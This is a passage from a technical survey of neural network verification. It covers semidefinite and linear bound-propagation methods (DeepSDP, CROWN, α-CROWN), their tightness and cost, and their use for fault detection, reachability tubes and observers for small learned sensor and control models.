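Σᵢ τᵢ[1 − (xᵢ − cᵢ)ᵀPᵢ⁻¹(xᵢ − cᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the part of the input that comes from reading i. Their two example networks lead to small programs. The first has four inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 2 neurons, and two outputs, so the matrix has 19 rows. The second has eight inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 5 neurons, and two outputs, which gives 36 rows. However, each new reading moves the centres cᵢ, so the program has to run again at every time step.

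### What interval bounds add

The quadratic conditions hold for every possible pre-activation, but many neurons behave more simply over the allowed inputs. The program's bounds can be needlessly loose if its constraints don't reflect this.

For a single neuron y = ReLU(x − 1.25) with x between −1 and 1, the pre-activation is at most −0.25, so the output is always 0. But the best upper bound the program can give from the conditions above is 0.2.

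The reason is that the program only uses weighted sums of the conditions. A proof of this kind also covers any collection of made-up points that meet the conditions on average. Consider these two:

| | x | h = x − 1.25 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 1.317 | 0.067 | 0.658 |
| Second point | −0.517 | −1.767 | −0.258 |

Neither point is possible, because the first has x above 1 and the second has a negative output. On average, however, they satisfy the conditions: x² is 1, z² equals hz, and z is above both h and 0. The average of z is 0.2, so no weighted sum of the conditions can prove an upper limit on z below 0.2.

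Interval bounds solve this problem. Before running the SDP, Fazlyab and colleagues use IBP to bound every pre-activation. They then sort the neurons as follows:

- If a neuron is always off, z ≥ 0 holds with equality, so ηᵢ can have either sign.
- If a neuron is always on, z ≥ h holds with equality, so νᵢ can have either sign.
- If two neurons are both always on or both always off, their pair inequality holds with equality, so λᵢⱼ can have either sign.

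More freedom in the multipliers allows more proofs. In the example, IBP marks the neuron as always off, and setting η = −1 then proves y ≤ 0 immediately.

Marking does not help unstable neurons. For y = ReLU(x − 0.6), again with x between −1 and 1, the true maximum is 0.4. IBP gives this value exactly, but the SDP gives an upper bound of 0.417. So an SDP can give a looser bound than intervals if it uses the intervals only for marking. Adding the intervals as quadratic constraints avoids this. If IBP shows that z lies between 0 and u, then z(u − z) ≥ 0, and with u = 0.4 this inequality alone gives the exact maximum. DeepSDP allows constraints of this form, but its standard set for ReLU does not include them.

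The preprint of the DeepSDP paper omits the λᵢ from the middle block of the matrix for marked neurons, although the general version includes them. Code that copies this formula literally and allows λᵢ of either sign uses an inequality that ReLU does not satisfy, so the program could issue false certificates.

### A single ellipsoid can hide a tight relaxation

The choice of output shape can matter as much as the conditions on the neurons. Suppose a pair of inputs ranges over the unit disc around the origin and each input passes through one ReLU. The reachable set is then the quarter disc from the earlier example.

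If the program bounds the output with linear limits, the limit is exact in every direction, and together the limits describe exactly the quarter disc. If it uses a single ellipse instead, the best it can certify is the whole unit disc, which has an area of 3.142.

The difference again comes from made-up points. Take any point u on the unit circle and its opposite −u, and let the neurons pass both through unchanged, so that z = x. The average of z is then zero, z² = xz holds for each neuron, and the pair inequality holds too, so the two points satisfy every condition on average. Linear limits depend only on the average of z, so the two points don't loosen them. The ellipse condition depends on the average of ‖Az + d‖², which equals ‖Au‖² + ‖d‖². This must be at most 1 for every u, so no half-axis of the ellipse can be shorter than 1.

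| Enclosure of the quarter disc | Area |
|---|---|
| Linear limits from the program, in all directions | 0.785 |
| Smallest possible ellipse | 1.220 |
| Program's ellipse with neuron bounds added | at most 1.571 |
| Projections onto one half-plane after another | 1.861 |
| Program's ellipse without neuron bounds | 3.142 |

The neuron bounds help because both outputs lie between 0 and 1. Summing the inequalities z₁(1 − z₁) ≥ 0 and z₂(1 − z₂) ≥ 0 gives the disc of radius 0.707 around (0.5, 0.5), which has half the area of the unit disc.

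This is an unfavourable case because the input disc is centred exactly where both neurons switch. The ellipse has less slack if most neurons stay on or stay off. Still, if users only need to check linear limits, it is better to bound those directly. The prediction ellipsoid is more useful when a later step, such as a fault detector, needs one compact set.

### When the program is exact

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* relates the accuracy of an SDP method to how faithfully it represents the network's computation and how it relaxes the constraints that are too hard to handle. For ReLU, the three single-neuron conditions represent the computation exactly, so any looseness in the bound comes from the relaxation, which allows averages over several points in place of a single point. The bound is exact if a single real point attains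 it.

For one neuron and an ellipsoidal input, the pre-activation ranges over an interval with centre m and half-width r. The program's upper limit is exact if m ≥ 0 or r ≥ 2|m|. Otherwise, the upper limit is r²/(4|m|), which is too high. For m = −0.6 and r = 1, this gives the 0.417 above. The upper limit is therefore too high for neurons that are off at the centre of the input set and stay off or barely switch on elsewhere in it.

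In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) study when the semidefinite relaxation is exact for networks with one hidden layer. They consider a single neuron, an ellipsoidal input set and a box input set. For the box, they reduce the question to single neurons if the weight matrix is diagonal, so each input feeds only one neuron. Few practical networks have this form.

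Their strongest claim is that DeepSDP is exact for one hidden layer when the input set is a ball and the output limits are linear. A change of coordinates turns an ellipsoid into a ball, so this would cover most sensor models with one hidden layer. But the claim cannot hold without further conditions, because ReLU(x − 0.6) is a counterexample.

Biases are not the only cause. Take three unit vectors a₁, a₂ and a₃ in the plane, 120 degrees apart, and the function

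f(x) = |a₁ᵀx| + |a₂ᵀx| + |a₃ᵀx|

A network with six hidden neurons and no biases computes f, because |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s). The maximum of f over the unit disc is 2, reached when x points along one of the three vectors, but the program only proves an upper bound of 2.12. If x is spread evenly over the unit circle, each (aₖᵀx)² averages 0.5, and the conditions then let each |aₖᵀx| average √0.5, or about 0.707. No single point in the disc reaches 0.707 for all three vectors at once. The pair inequalities do not remove the gap, because these averages also satisfy them.

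*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) gives narrower conditions for a related SDP without the pair inequalities. It considers the smallest input change that moves the hidden layer's output to within a distance ρ of a chosen target. Geometrically, the SDP replaces each number with a vector, and its answer is exact only if all the vectors lie along one line.

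For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the SDP finds the exact smallest change if every coordinate of the target is positive, ρ is small compared with the smallest coordinate, and the starting pre-activations are not too far from the target. These conditions involve the inverse of WWᵀ, which exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs. Hashemi and colleagues' first example network has four inputs and ten first-layer neurons, so the theorem does not apply to it.

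Zhang determines exactly when the bound is loose for a single neuron. If the target is 1 and the starting value x̂ is zero or negative, the SDP is loose when ρ lies between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1. With x̂ = −1, for example, it is exact for ρ = 0.4 but loose for ρ = 0.6. As in the one-neuron formula above, the looseness occurs when the neuron is off at the starting point.

Certification usually means checking whether any input in the noise set changes the class, rather than whether any brings the output near a target. Zhang finds that the SDP is often loose for the class-change problem. With several hidden layers, it is usually loose for both problems, and the only exception he proves is the trivial case in which the starting input already meets the target. Exactness results are therefore a poor guide to how loose the SDP will be for a practical network.

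### How tight DeepSDP is in experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues compare DeepSDP with three other methods on random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output. Each input can vary by 0.2 in either direction, so the input set is a box. The first method is a mixed-integer program, which finds the exact maximum by searching over the neurons' on-off patterns. The second is an SDP that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed in 2018, which uses the conditions on single neurons but not those on pairs. The third is a fast bound from linear programming. The table gives each method's average upper bound over 100 networks.

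| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier SDP | Linear programming | DeepSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.3 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 | 165 s |

DeepSDP's bound exceeds the exact maximum by about 5% with one hidden layer and 24% with two. There is no exact value for deeper networks, so the table does not show how much of the growth from 11 to 219 is due to looseness in the bound.

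Both SDPs give much tighter bounds than linear programming, and the gap widens with depth. With five layers, the linear programming bound is almost 14 times as high as DeepSDP's. The earlier SDP's bound is only 1% higher than DeepSDP's with one layer and 22% higher with five, which fits the finding that cross-layer pairs matter most in deep networks.

The exact method took 0.04 seconds with one hidden layer, less than either SDP, and 26 seconds with two. For a very small sensor model, an exact search may be both faster and tighter than an SDP. This comparison is for box input sets. With an ellipsoidal set, the exact search must solve problems with a quadratic constraint, which are harder than linear ones.

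These networks have random weights. Training changes how much slack a method leaves, as it does for IBP, so the results show how the methods rank but do not predict the slack for a trained estimator.

### The cost of a full semidefinite program

The main matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, plus a few more. Solvers repeatedly factorise matrices of this size, and the work grows with the cube of the number of rows. Chiu and colleagues give this cubic growth as the reason SDP verifiers only suit small models.

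Each multiplier adds to the computation needed to solve the program. The input set needs one multiplier per ellipsoid, or one per input for a box. For a network of n neurons, the single-neuron conditions need 3n. Including every pair of neurons adds n(n − 1)/2 more, which is 4,950 for 100 neurons and 499,500 for 1,000. Fazlyab and colleagues consider it infeasible to include all pairs even for medium-sized networks. They also found that most pairs do not tighten the bound, but they had no way to tell in advance which ones would.

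Even without pairs, memory soon becomes a problem. A standard solver sets up a system of equations with one unknown per multiplier. With 10,000 neurons there are 30,000 multipliers, and storing the system takes about 7 gigabytes. Solving it takes about nine trillion operations, and the solver must do this dozens of times. With 100,000 neurons, the storage grows to about 720 gigabytes and the work increases a thousandfold. Ten thousand neurons is therefore a rough practical limit for general-purpose solvers, and the limit is far lower if results are needed within seconds.

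The network's layered structure can reduce the solver's work. Without cross-layer pairs, the conditions for a neuron involve only its own layer and the previous one, so the main matrix has zero blocks wherever two layers are not neighbours. By a theorem on sparse matrices, the solver can then replace the condition on the full matrix with conditions on smaller overlapping blocks, each covering two neighbouring layers, without changing the result. For L layers of equal width, this reduces the factorisation work by a factor of roughly L²/8, or about 50 for 20 layers, before the overhead of linking the blocks. The factor is only about 3 for five layers, and there is no saving for a single wide layer.

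Cross-layer pairs make DeepSDP tighter for deep networks, but they reduce this saving. A pair of neurons in neighbouring layers involves three layers, so it requires larger blocks. A pair that joins the first layer to the last fills in much of the matrix and removes most of the saving.

Lan, Lomuscio and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, keep the small layer-wise blocks and recover tightness by multiplying pairs of known linear inequalities to obtain new ones. For example, z ≥ 0 and u − z ≥ 0 give z(u − z) ≥ 0, the constraint that repaired the one-neuron example. The products become linear constraints on the entries of the SDP's matrix. Their algorithm adds these constraints a few at a time, so the user can stop once the bound is good enough. They report that theirs was the tightest SDP relaxation for ReLU networks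 published at that time.

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, combine an SDP with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. They prove that this can reduce the remaining slack to zero. However, each case needs its own SDP, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

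The small estimators of Hashemi and colleagues don't need these savings, because any solver can easily handle a matrix with 36 rows. Image classifiers with tens of thousands of neurons need a different approach, so Chiu and colleagues use the SDP only to derive linear bounds that are quick to compute.

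## Neural estimators, fault detection and repeated prediction

Hashemi and colleagues use the prediction ellipsoid to detect faults, raising an alarm if a new measurement is further from the prediction than sensor noise alone could cause. The network gets new measurements at every time step, so the uncertainty in its inputs stays the same size. Forecasts over several steps are harder to certify because each prediction becomes an input to the next one and passes on its uncertainty.

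### When the detector raises an alarm

The network predicts the next measurement yₖ₊₁ from the current one and the N before it. Let y*ₖ be the value a noise-free sensor would measure at step k, so that yₖ = y*ₖ + vₖ.

Suppose every noise vector vₖ lies in its confidence ellipsoid E(0, V), where V is the scaled covariance matrix. Each past noise-free value then lies in an ellipsoid of the same shape around its reading. From these N + 1 input ellipsoids, the semidefinite program computes a prediction ellipsoid E(c, P), which must contain the network's prediction from the noise-free values. If the network is accurate, this prediction equals y*ₖ₊₁. The new reading adds one more noise vector from E(0, V), so it must lie in

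E(c, P) ⊕ E(0, V)

where ⊕ denotes the sum of the two sets. The detector raises an alarm if yₖ₊₁ lies outside this set.

Hashemi and colleagues recommend testing the exact sum instead of enclosing it in an ellipsoid, which would make the permitted region larger and hide some faults. The formula for outer ellipsoids of a sum gives a simple exact test. A point y lies in the sum if and only if

(y − c)ᵀ[(1 + 1/β)P + (1 + β)V]⁻¹(y − c) ≤ 1 for every β > 0

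This works because, in every direction, one of these outer ellipsoids extends exactly as far as the sum does. The detector therefore only has to search over the single number β, and one value that violates the inequality justifies an alarm.

### The false-alarm bound

On a healthy plant, a false alarm requires at least one noise vector to leave its ellipsoid. The argument involves N + 2 of them: one for each of the N + 1 inputs and one for the new reading. If they are independent, all of them stay inside with probability p^(N+2). The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most

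1 − p^(N+2)

With p = 95%, this is 14.26% for N = 1 and 22.62% for N = 3. Guaranteeing at most 1% for N = 1 would require p = 99.67%, which makes the noise ellipses of two sensors 38% wider.

The bound depends only weakly on independence. Without independence, it becomes (N + 2)(1 − p), which is 15% for N = 1 and 25% for N = 3. Even with independent noise, false alarms can cluster, because each reading is used in N + 2 consecutive tests and one extreme reading can cause several alarms in a row.

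The assumption that the network is accurate matters much more, because model error can cause false alarms even when all the noise stays within its limits. If engineers add an ellipsoid for this error, they have to estimate its size from noisy recordings, so the false-alarm bound also depends on that estimate.

### Two simulated plants

In the first experiment, a slider moves along a rotating beam, and sensors measure its two coordinates. At each time step, the simulation rotates the slider's position by 108 degrees and shrinks its distance from the origin by 20%. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.15 in each coordinate. The network has hidden layers of 10 and 2 neurons and takes the current measurement and one earlier measurement as input.

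The second plant is a pair of water tanks, in which the upper tank drains into the lower one. Its network has hidden layers of 20 and 5 neurons and takes the current measurement and three earlier ones as input. Both experiments use p = 95%.

| Plant | Condition | Alarm rate | Bound on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | healthy | 0.7% | 14.26% |
| Beam | shaft vibrates, moving the slider by up to 0.3 in each coordinate | 27.17% | – |
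| Beam | sensor adds 0.3 to both coordinates | 25.35% | – |
| Tanks | healthy | 0% | 22.62% |
| Tanks | 20% of the lower drain blocked | 58.1% | – |

Both beam faults raise the alarm rate more than 35-fold, but about three out of four time steps still pass without an alarm. An operator would therefore do better to count alarms over a period than to judge each step separately. The theory gives no lower bound on how often the detector catches a fault.

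A constant sensor error can be harder to detect in a plant that changes slowly. If each reading nearly equals the one before, a network may learn to repeat recent readings. Once all its inputs contain the error, the prediction shifts by about as much as the new reading does, and the alarms stop. The beam does not have this problem because its rotation changes the direction of the error in the prediction.

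Most of the alarms for the blocked drain probably come from poor predictions at unusual water levels. In steady state, the outflow must still match the inflow. The outflow is proportional to the drain's area times the square root of the water level, so the level ends up 56% higher. By the published equations, an exact model of the healthy tanks would predict that this level falls by only 0.075 in the 0.02 seconds before the next reading. That is half the noise's standard deviation, too little to cause alarms at more than half of all steps. The prediction errors help to reveal the blockage, but they would also cause false alarms if a healthy plant moved to a new operating level.

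### Training on noisy readings

Hashemi and colleagues also trained a beam network on noise-free data. Under otherwise identical conditions, its prediction ellipse was larger than that of the network trained on noisy data.

The beam's equations suggest why. Let R be the rotation by 108 degrees. Without noise, the next position is 0.8R times the current one and also 0.64R² times the one before. A linear predictor can therefore give the current reading any weight w and the earlier one 1 − w and still be perfect on noise-free data. If noise can move each reading by r, it can move the prediction by up to

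(0.8|w| + 0.64|1 − w|) r

This is 0.72r for w = 0.5 but 3.68r for w = 3. Noise-free training does not favour either weight, whereas noisy training penalises w = 3 because that weight amplifies the noise.

Training on noisy inputs can also make the network less accurate on noise-free ones. Suppose the true values of a single quantity vary around zero with variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The best linear estimate of the true value from one reading is 0.8 times the reading. If the reading is noise-free, this estimate is 20% too close to zero. Such training makes the prediction ellipsoid smaller, but it also makes the accuracy assumption behind the false-alarm bound harder to satisfy.

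### Why false alarms are so rare

At step 20 of the beam simulation, the prediction ellipse fits closely around the network's possible outputs, so a loose ellipse is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between 0.7% and 14.26%. Hashemi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the predictions are distributed inside the ellipse.

The linear predictor with w = 0.5 shows the effect. Assume that the noise has standard deviation σ and is independent between the two coordinates, so that the 95% noise ellipse is a disc of radius 2.45σ. The prediction disc is 0.72 times as wide. An alarm therefore needs a difference of 2.45σ × 1.72, or 4.21σ, between the reading and the prediction. The three noise vectors rarely push in the same direction, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of only

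√(1 + 0.4² + 0.32²) σ ≈ 1.12σ

in each coordinate. It exceeds 4.21σ about 0.09% of the time. The threshold has to allow for all three errors adding up in full, whereas random errors usually cancel in part. The proof also counts every case in which a noise vector leaves its ellipse, even though most of these cases cause no alarm.

Engineers can make the detector more sensitive by lowering p, but the bound on the false alarm rate then becomes very loose. With p = 75%, this predictor would raise false alarms 3.9% of the time, while the bound would be 58%. To tune the detector to a particular false alarm rate, engineers have to measure the rate on healthy data.

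Both experiments use only simulated data, and each plant has only two measured quantities. Neither experiment compares the detector with a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise, or with a threshold taken from healthy recordings. The beam is also easy to predict. After 20 steps, the slider's distance from the origin is about 1% of its starting value, so a network that always outputs zero would be almost perfect unless the slider starts very far away. For the tanks, it is unclear whether a live detector could run fast enough, since it would have to solve 50 semidefinite programs per second.

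### Feeding predictions back as inputs

An estimator can also use its previous prediction as an input. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this because it complicates training and would make the bounds on the network's inputs change over time. A forecast several steps ahead has to use earlier predictions because the later measurements do not exist yet.

Let X₀ be the set of possible starting values and f the network. The true reachable sets satisfy Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ). A verifier instead computes enclosures Rₜ, starting from R₀ = X₀ and choosing each Rₜ₊₁ to contain f(Rₜ). As in layer-by-layer propagation, every Rₜ contains Xₜ, but each step carries forward the earlier overestimation and adds more.

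For the beam, each step shrinks the true set by 20%, but enclosing the rotated set in an upright box widens it by 26%, so the box grows by about 0.8% per step. After 20 steps, the rotations add up to six full turns, so a square starting set is upright again and has 1.2% of its original width. The computed box is then about 100 times too wide. Because the steps are linear, a starting disc or ellipse would remain an ellipse and could be tracked exactly.

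Now suppose that new noise of size d enters at each step and that every enclosure is a fraction s too wide. The radius r then follows

rₜ₊₁ = 0.8(1 + s)rₜ + d

The enclosure's size settles at 5d without slack, at 8.3d with 10% slack per step, and at 25d with 20%. At 25%, the slack cancels the shrinking, and the enclosure grows forever even though the true set stays bounded. In general, if a system shrinks its set by a factor a at each step and each step adds a fraction s of slack, the enclosure stays bounded only if a(1 + s) < 1.

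One remedy is to treat t steps as a single network with t times as many layers and bound it with one semidefinite program. But the work grows with the cube of the number of steps, so ten steps would take roughly 1,000 times as much work as one.

### Neural controllers with noisy sensors

The same recursion occurs when a network controls a system. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) study systems with linear dynamics in which a neural controller reads noisy sensors and chooses an action at each step. They assume known bounds on the sensor noise and on random disturbances to the state.

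The Reach-LP method uses the verifier CROWN to find two linear functions of the sensor reading that bound the controller's output from below and above. Substituting these functions into the equations of motion gives linear bounds on the next state in terms of the current state, the sensor noise and the disturbance. A closed-form formula gives the extremes of these bounds over the current enclosure. These extremes define the next enclosure, and the process repeats.

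The substitution keeps the link between the state and the controller's action. For example, suppose the next state is x + u, where the action is u = −0.5x and x lies between −1 and 1. A method that bounds the action separately gives a range of ±0.5 for u and therefore ±1.5 for the next state. Substituting first gives a next state of 0.5x, which has a range of ±0.5. After five steps, the range is ±7.6 with separate bounds and ±0.03 with substitution. If the sensor also has noise of up to 0.1, the action changes by up to 0.05, and the range with substitution settles at ±0.1.

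Everett and colleagues tested this without noise on a system with two states and a controller with two hidden layers of five neurons. In the table, an error of 0 means the enclosure has the same area as the smallest box around sampled states, and an error of 1 means twice that area.

| Method | Network and dynamics | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | separate | 654,556 | 0.02 s |
| IBP with splitting | separate | 70,218 | 0.89 s |
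| Reach-LP | joint | 1,590 | 0.02 s |
| Reach-SDP, a semidefinite method | joint | 207 | 43 s |
| Reach-LP, starting set split into 16 parts | joint | 34 | 0.26 s |
| Reach-SDP, starting set split into 16 parts | joint | 12 | 670 s |

With splitting, the linear method was tighter and about 160 times faster than the semidefinite method without splitting. Splitting suits this system because it has only two states. The errors somewhat overstate the conservatism because they are measured against sampled states.

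In a test on a six-state quadrotor with sensor errors of up to 0.001 and disturbances of up to 0.005, Reach-LP computed enclosures for 12 steps in 0.11 seconds. Even so, Everett and colleagues named the build-up of error over many steps as an open problem.

### Ellipsoidal tubes for learned dynamics

A tube is a sequence of enclosures, one for each future time step. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) computes ellipsoidal tubes for a system whose behaviour several networks have learned from data. Each network predicts the next state and the variance of the random disturbance. The paper's method, UPSi, uses the tube to check the actions of a robot that is still learning, and changes an action if the tube would leave the safe region.

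The centre of the tube follows the networks' combined prediction. Let F be the derivative of the prediction at the centre, including the effect of any feedback control, and let D be the shape matrix of the disturbance's ellipsoid. One step turns the shape matrix P into

Q = (1 + 1/β)FPFᵀ + (1 + β)D

P′ = (1 + 1/τ)Q + (1 + τ)e²I

The first line encloses the sum of the old uncertainty and the new disturbance. The second adds a ball of radius e for the linearisation error, the difference between the real dynamics and their linear approximation. Frauenknecht and colleagues choose β and τ to minimise the trace of each result.

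The linearisation error can make the tube unstable. If there is no feedback and the size of the disturbance does not depend on the state, e is ℓr²/2, where r is the longest half-axis of the ellipsoid and ℓ limits how fast the derivative changes. In one dimension, with F = 0.8, ℓ = 1 and a disturbance of up to d, the recursion becomes

rₜ₊₁ = 0.8rₜ + 0.5rₜ² + d

For d = 0.01, the radius settles at 0.059, close to the 0.05 of a linear system. For d = 0.03, a linear system would settle at 0.15, but this tube never settles. Starting from zero, its radius is 0.28 after 20 steps, 0.51 after 30 and above 400 after 40. A tube can therefore look reasonable for many steps before it diverges.

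Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every possible future state if the combined prediction has no bias, the networks do not underestimate the disturbance, and ℓ and similar constants are known. The method relies on the networks only where they largely agree, but they can agree and still be wrong. The researchers tested it on a simulated cart that balances a pole, assuming that the constants were known, and all 100,000 runs stayed inside the tube.

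The learning experiments used a simpler rule that adds the variances of the old uncertainty and the new disturbance. For a linear system with F = 0.8, this makes the long-run tube a third as wide as adding the worst cases does, but the simpler tube has no formal guarantee. In tests on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone, the robot broke safety limits less often than with an earlier filter and learned about as well as with no filter.

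### Faster bounds on the linearisation error

Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, compute bounds on the linearisation error that are valid only near the planned path. For a neural model, CROWN provides linear lower and upper bounds on the output. Subtracting the model's linearisation from each gives two linear functions that bound the error, and their extremes over a box are easy to find. For example, suppose the linearisation at x = 0 is 0.9x and the output lies within 0.1 of 0.8x for x between −1 and 1. The error then lies within 0.1 of −0.1x, so its magnitude is at most 0.2.

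Their program, GPUSLS-LEO, describes the tube with zonotopes, the sets used in affine arithmetic. The sum of two zonotopes is again a zonotope, so the program can add disturbances without enclosing the result in another set, although the description gets longer with each step. On a seven-state satellite model, zonotopes made the tubes 45% smaller than those from an ellipsoidal version of the same method. Including the linearisation error widened the tubes by only 4%.

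The linearisation error matters much more for a neural model of a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. When the tubes were computed without it, some simulated runs left them. Including it nearly doubled the width of the tubes, which then contained every run. Fang and colleagues reduced the width by 8% by steering the program towards paths with a smaller linearisation error.

Their largest demonstrations use known equations instead of neural models. These include a system with 168 states, a plan 7,500 steps long and a rate of up to 67 updates per second. For the neural block-pushing model, one iteration took 762 milliseconds, within its one-second time step.

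Neither these tubes nor those of Frauenknecht and colleagues cover sensor noise, because both methods start from an exactly known state. Without feedback control, the ellipsoidal recursion could start from the noise ellipsoid of the latest reading instead of a single point. With feedback, sensor noise would also disturb the control actions at every step. Fang and colleagues leave this case to future work, and their guarantee does not cover differences between the learned model and the real system.

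### Observers that forget old errors

An observer estimates the full state of a system from a continuous stream of measurements. Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, certify a type of observer that combines a simple linear filter with neural networks. The filter has its own internal state ẑ, which follows

dẑ/dt = Aẑ + By

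where y is the measurement and A is a stable matrix, so the influence of old errors fades. One network, T, learns which filter state corresponds to each system state x. A second network turns ẑ back into an estimate of x. Unlike the detector of Hashemi and colleagues, this method needs the system's equations.

The difference e between ẑ and T(x) follows

de/dt = Ae − ρ + Bv

where v is the sensor noise and ρ measures how far T is from satisfying the equation that would make it exact. Because A is stable, limits on ρ and v imply a limit on e that holds in the long run. No step-by-step enclosure is necessary. The verifier α,β-CROWN certifies three numbers over a chosen region:

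- the largest possible size of ρ
- a Lipschitz constant for the second network, which limits how much it can amplify e
- the largest error that remains when the two networks convert x to a filter state and back

Berin-Costain and colleagues test two oscillators with two states each, of which the sensor measures one. For the reverse Duffing oscillator without noise, the certified long-run error is 0.181. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the three numbers are 0.0077, 23 and 0.023, and the slowest part of the filter decays at rate 2. The bound is

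23 × 0.0077/2 + 0.023 ≈ 0.112

Sensor noise of up to 0.033 raises this bound to 0.685. The noise contributes about 0.57 of that total, mainly because the bound allows the second network to amplify errors by a factor of 23. The matrix A is diagonal in these experiments, so each coordinate of the filter has its own simple limit, and combining these limits lowers the total bound to about 0.57. The largest noise value in the simulation was 0.033, so a real installation would need a limit from the sensor's specification instead.

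The proof also requires the Lipschitz constant to hold at every state the filter can reach. Berin-Costain and colleagues define it only for filter states that T can produce. Since the system has two state variables and the filter has five, these states form at most a two-dimensional surface in five-dimensional space, and noise can push the filter off it. A safe certificate should use a constant computed over a region that extends beyond this surface by at least the bound on e.

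## Ellipsoids inside linear bound propagation

Full semidefinite programs become impractical at around ten thousand neurons. Verifiers for larger networks mostly use linear bound propagation, which bounds the output from above and below by linear functions of the input. CROWN, the best-known family of these methods, bounds each neuron separately, which suits boxes but loses much of the information in an ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN and its successor recover some of this information by deriving the linear bounds from a semidefinite program, without solving that program for each network.

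### Two lines around each ReLU

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN. Suppose a neuron is unstable, with a pre-activation h between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output then lies between two lines:

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. A stable neuron needs no approximation, because it always outputs 0 or always outputs h.

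To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN works backwards through the network:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the formula for the pre-activations, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's ReLU outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input remains, then find the function's maximum over the input set.

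The last step has an exact formula for both boxes and ellipsoids.

In the example network, both pre-activations lie in [−0.207, 1.207] when the input lies in the disc, so the upper line is 0.854h + 0.177. The output is y = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂), so CROWN uses the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second:

y ≤ 0.854h₁ + 0.177 − αh₂

With α = 0.854, substituting h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ cancels x₁ and leaves

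y ≤ 1.707x₂ + 0.177

Since x₂ is at most 0.5, y is at most 1.030 and, by symmetry, at least −1.030. CROWN improves on IBP's ±1.207 because it keeps the link between the two neurons until the last step. In layers where every neuron is stable, it multiplies the weight matrices together, so there is no wrapping effect.

In a deeper network, CROWN needs the limits l and u for every hidden neuron, which it computes by treating each neuron as an output and running the backward pass from there. For m layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations, compared with mn² for IBP. Even so, Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

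The method also works for smooth activations, with tangents and chords as the two lines. For the tanh version of the example with noise radius 0.5, CROWN's standard lines give ±1.05, slightly worse than IBP. Moving the upper line's point of contact to h = 0.9 tightens this to ±0.83, close to the true range of ±0.81. With noise radius 0.05, a tangent at the centre and a chord give ±0.080, and the true range is ±0.079. Both results are tighter than those of the layer-by-layer ellipsoid methods.

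### Optimizing the slope

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the choice affects only how tight the bound is. Zhang and colleagues use α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and ReLU. This choice increased the noise size they could certify on large networks by up to 26% compared with an earlier method that gave both lines the same slope.

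The rule does not always pick the best slope. If the example's input set is the square around the disc, the pre-activations lie in [−0.5, 1.5] and the upper bound is

y ≤ (0.75 − α)x₁ + (0.75 + α)x₂ + 0.375

The rule sets α = 1, which gives a maximum of 1.25. This is outside the permitted range of ±1.2, so the certificate fails. With α = 0.75, the maximum is 1.125 and the certificate succeeds.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore optimise the slopes by gradient descent, a method that became known as α-CROWN. On the square, the bound rises by 0.5 per unit of α when α is above 0.75, so one gradient step with a step size of 0.5 moves α from 1 to 0.75. If a step takes a slope outside the range from 0 to 1, the program resets it to the nearest end. The bound remains valid throughout, so the user can stop at any time. On the disc, the rule gives 1.033, and the best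 slope gives the 1.030 above.

A linear programming solver can also use these lines, with both z ≥ 0 and z ≥ h as lower limits on each ReLU output z. If the intervals [l, u] stay fixed, α-CROWN with the best slopes gives the same bound as the solver. It can also give a tighter bound, because its slopes tighten the intervals in later layers, which the linear program cannot change. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN on a graphics processor (GPU) was one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this type of linear relaxation as the basis of state-of-the-art verification.

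α-CROWN is sound but incomplete. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, the verifier α,β-CROWN tries it first and splits the problem into cases only if the bounds are too loose. A tutorial on this verifier, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), assumes that the input set is a box.

### How a box inflates a ball

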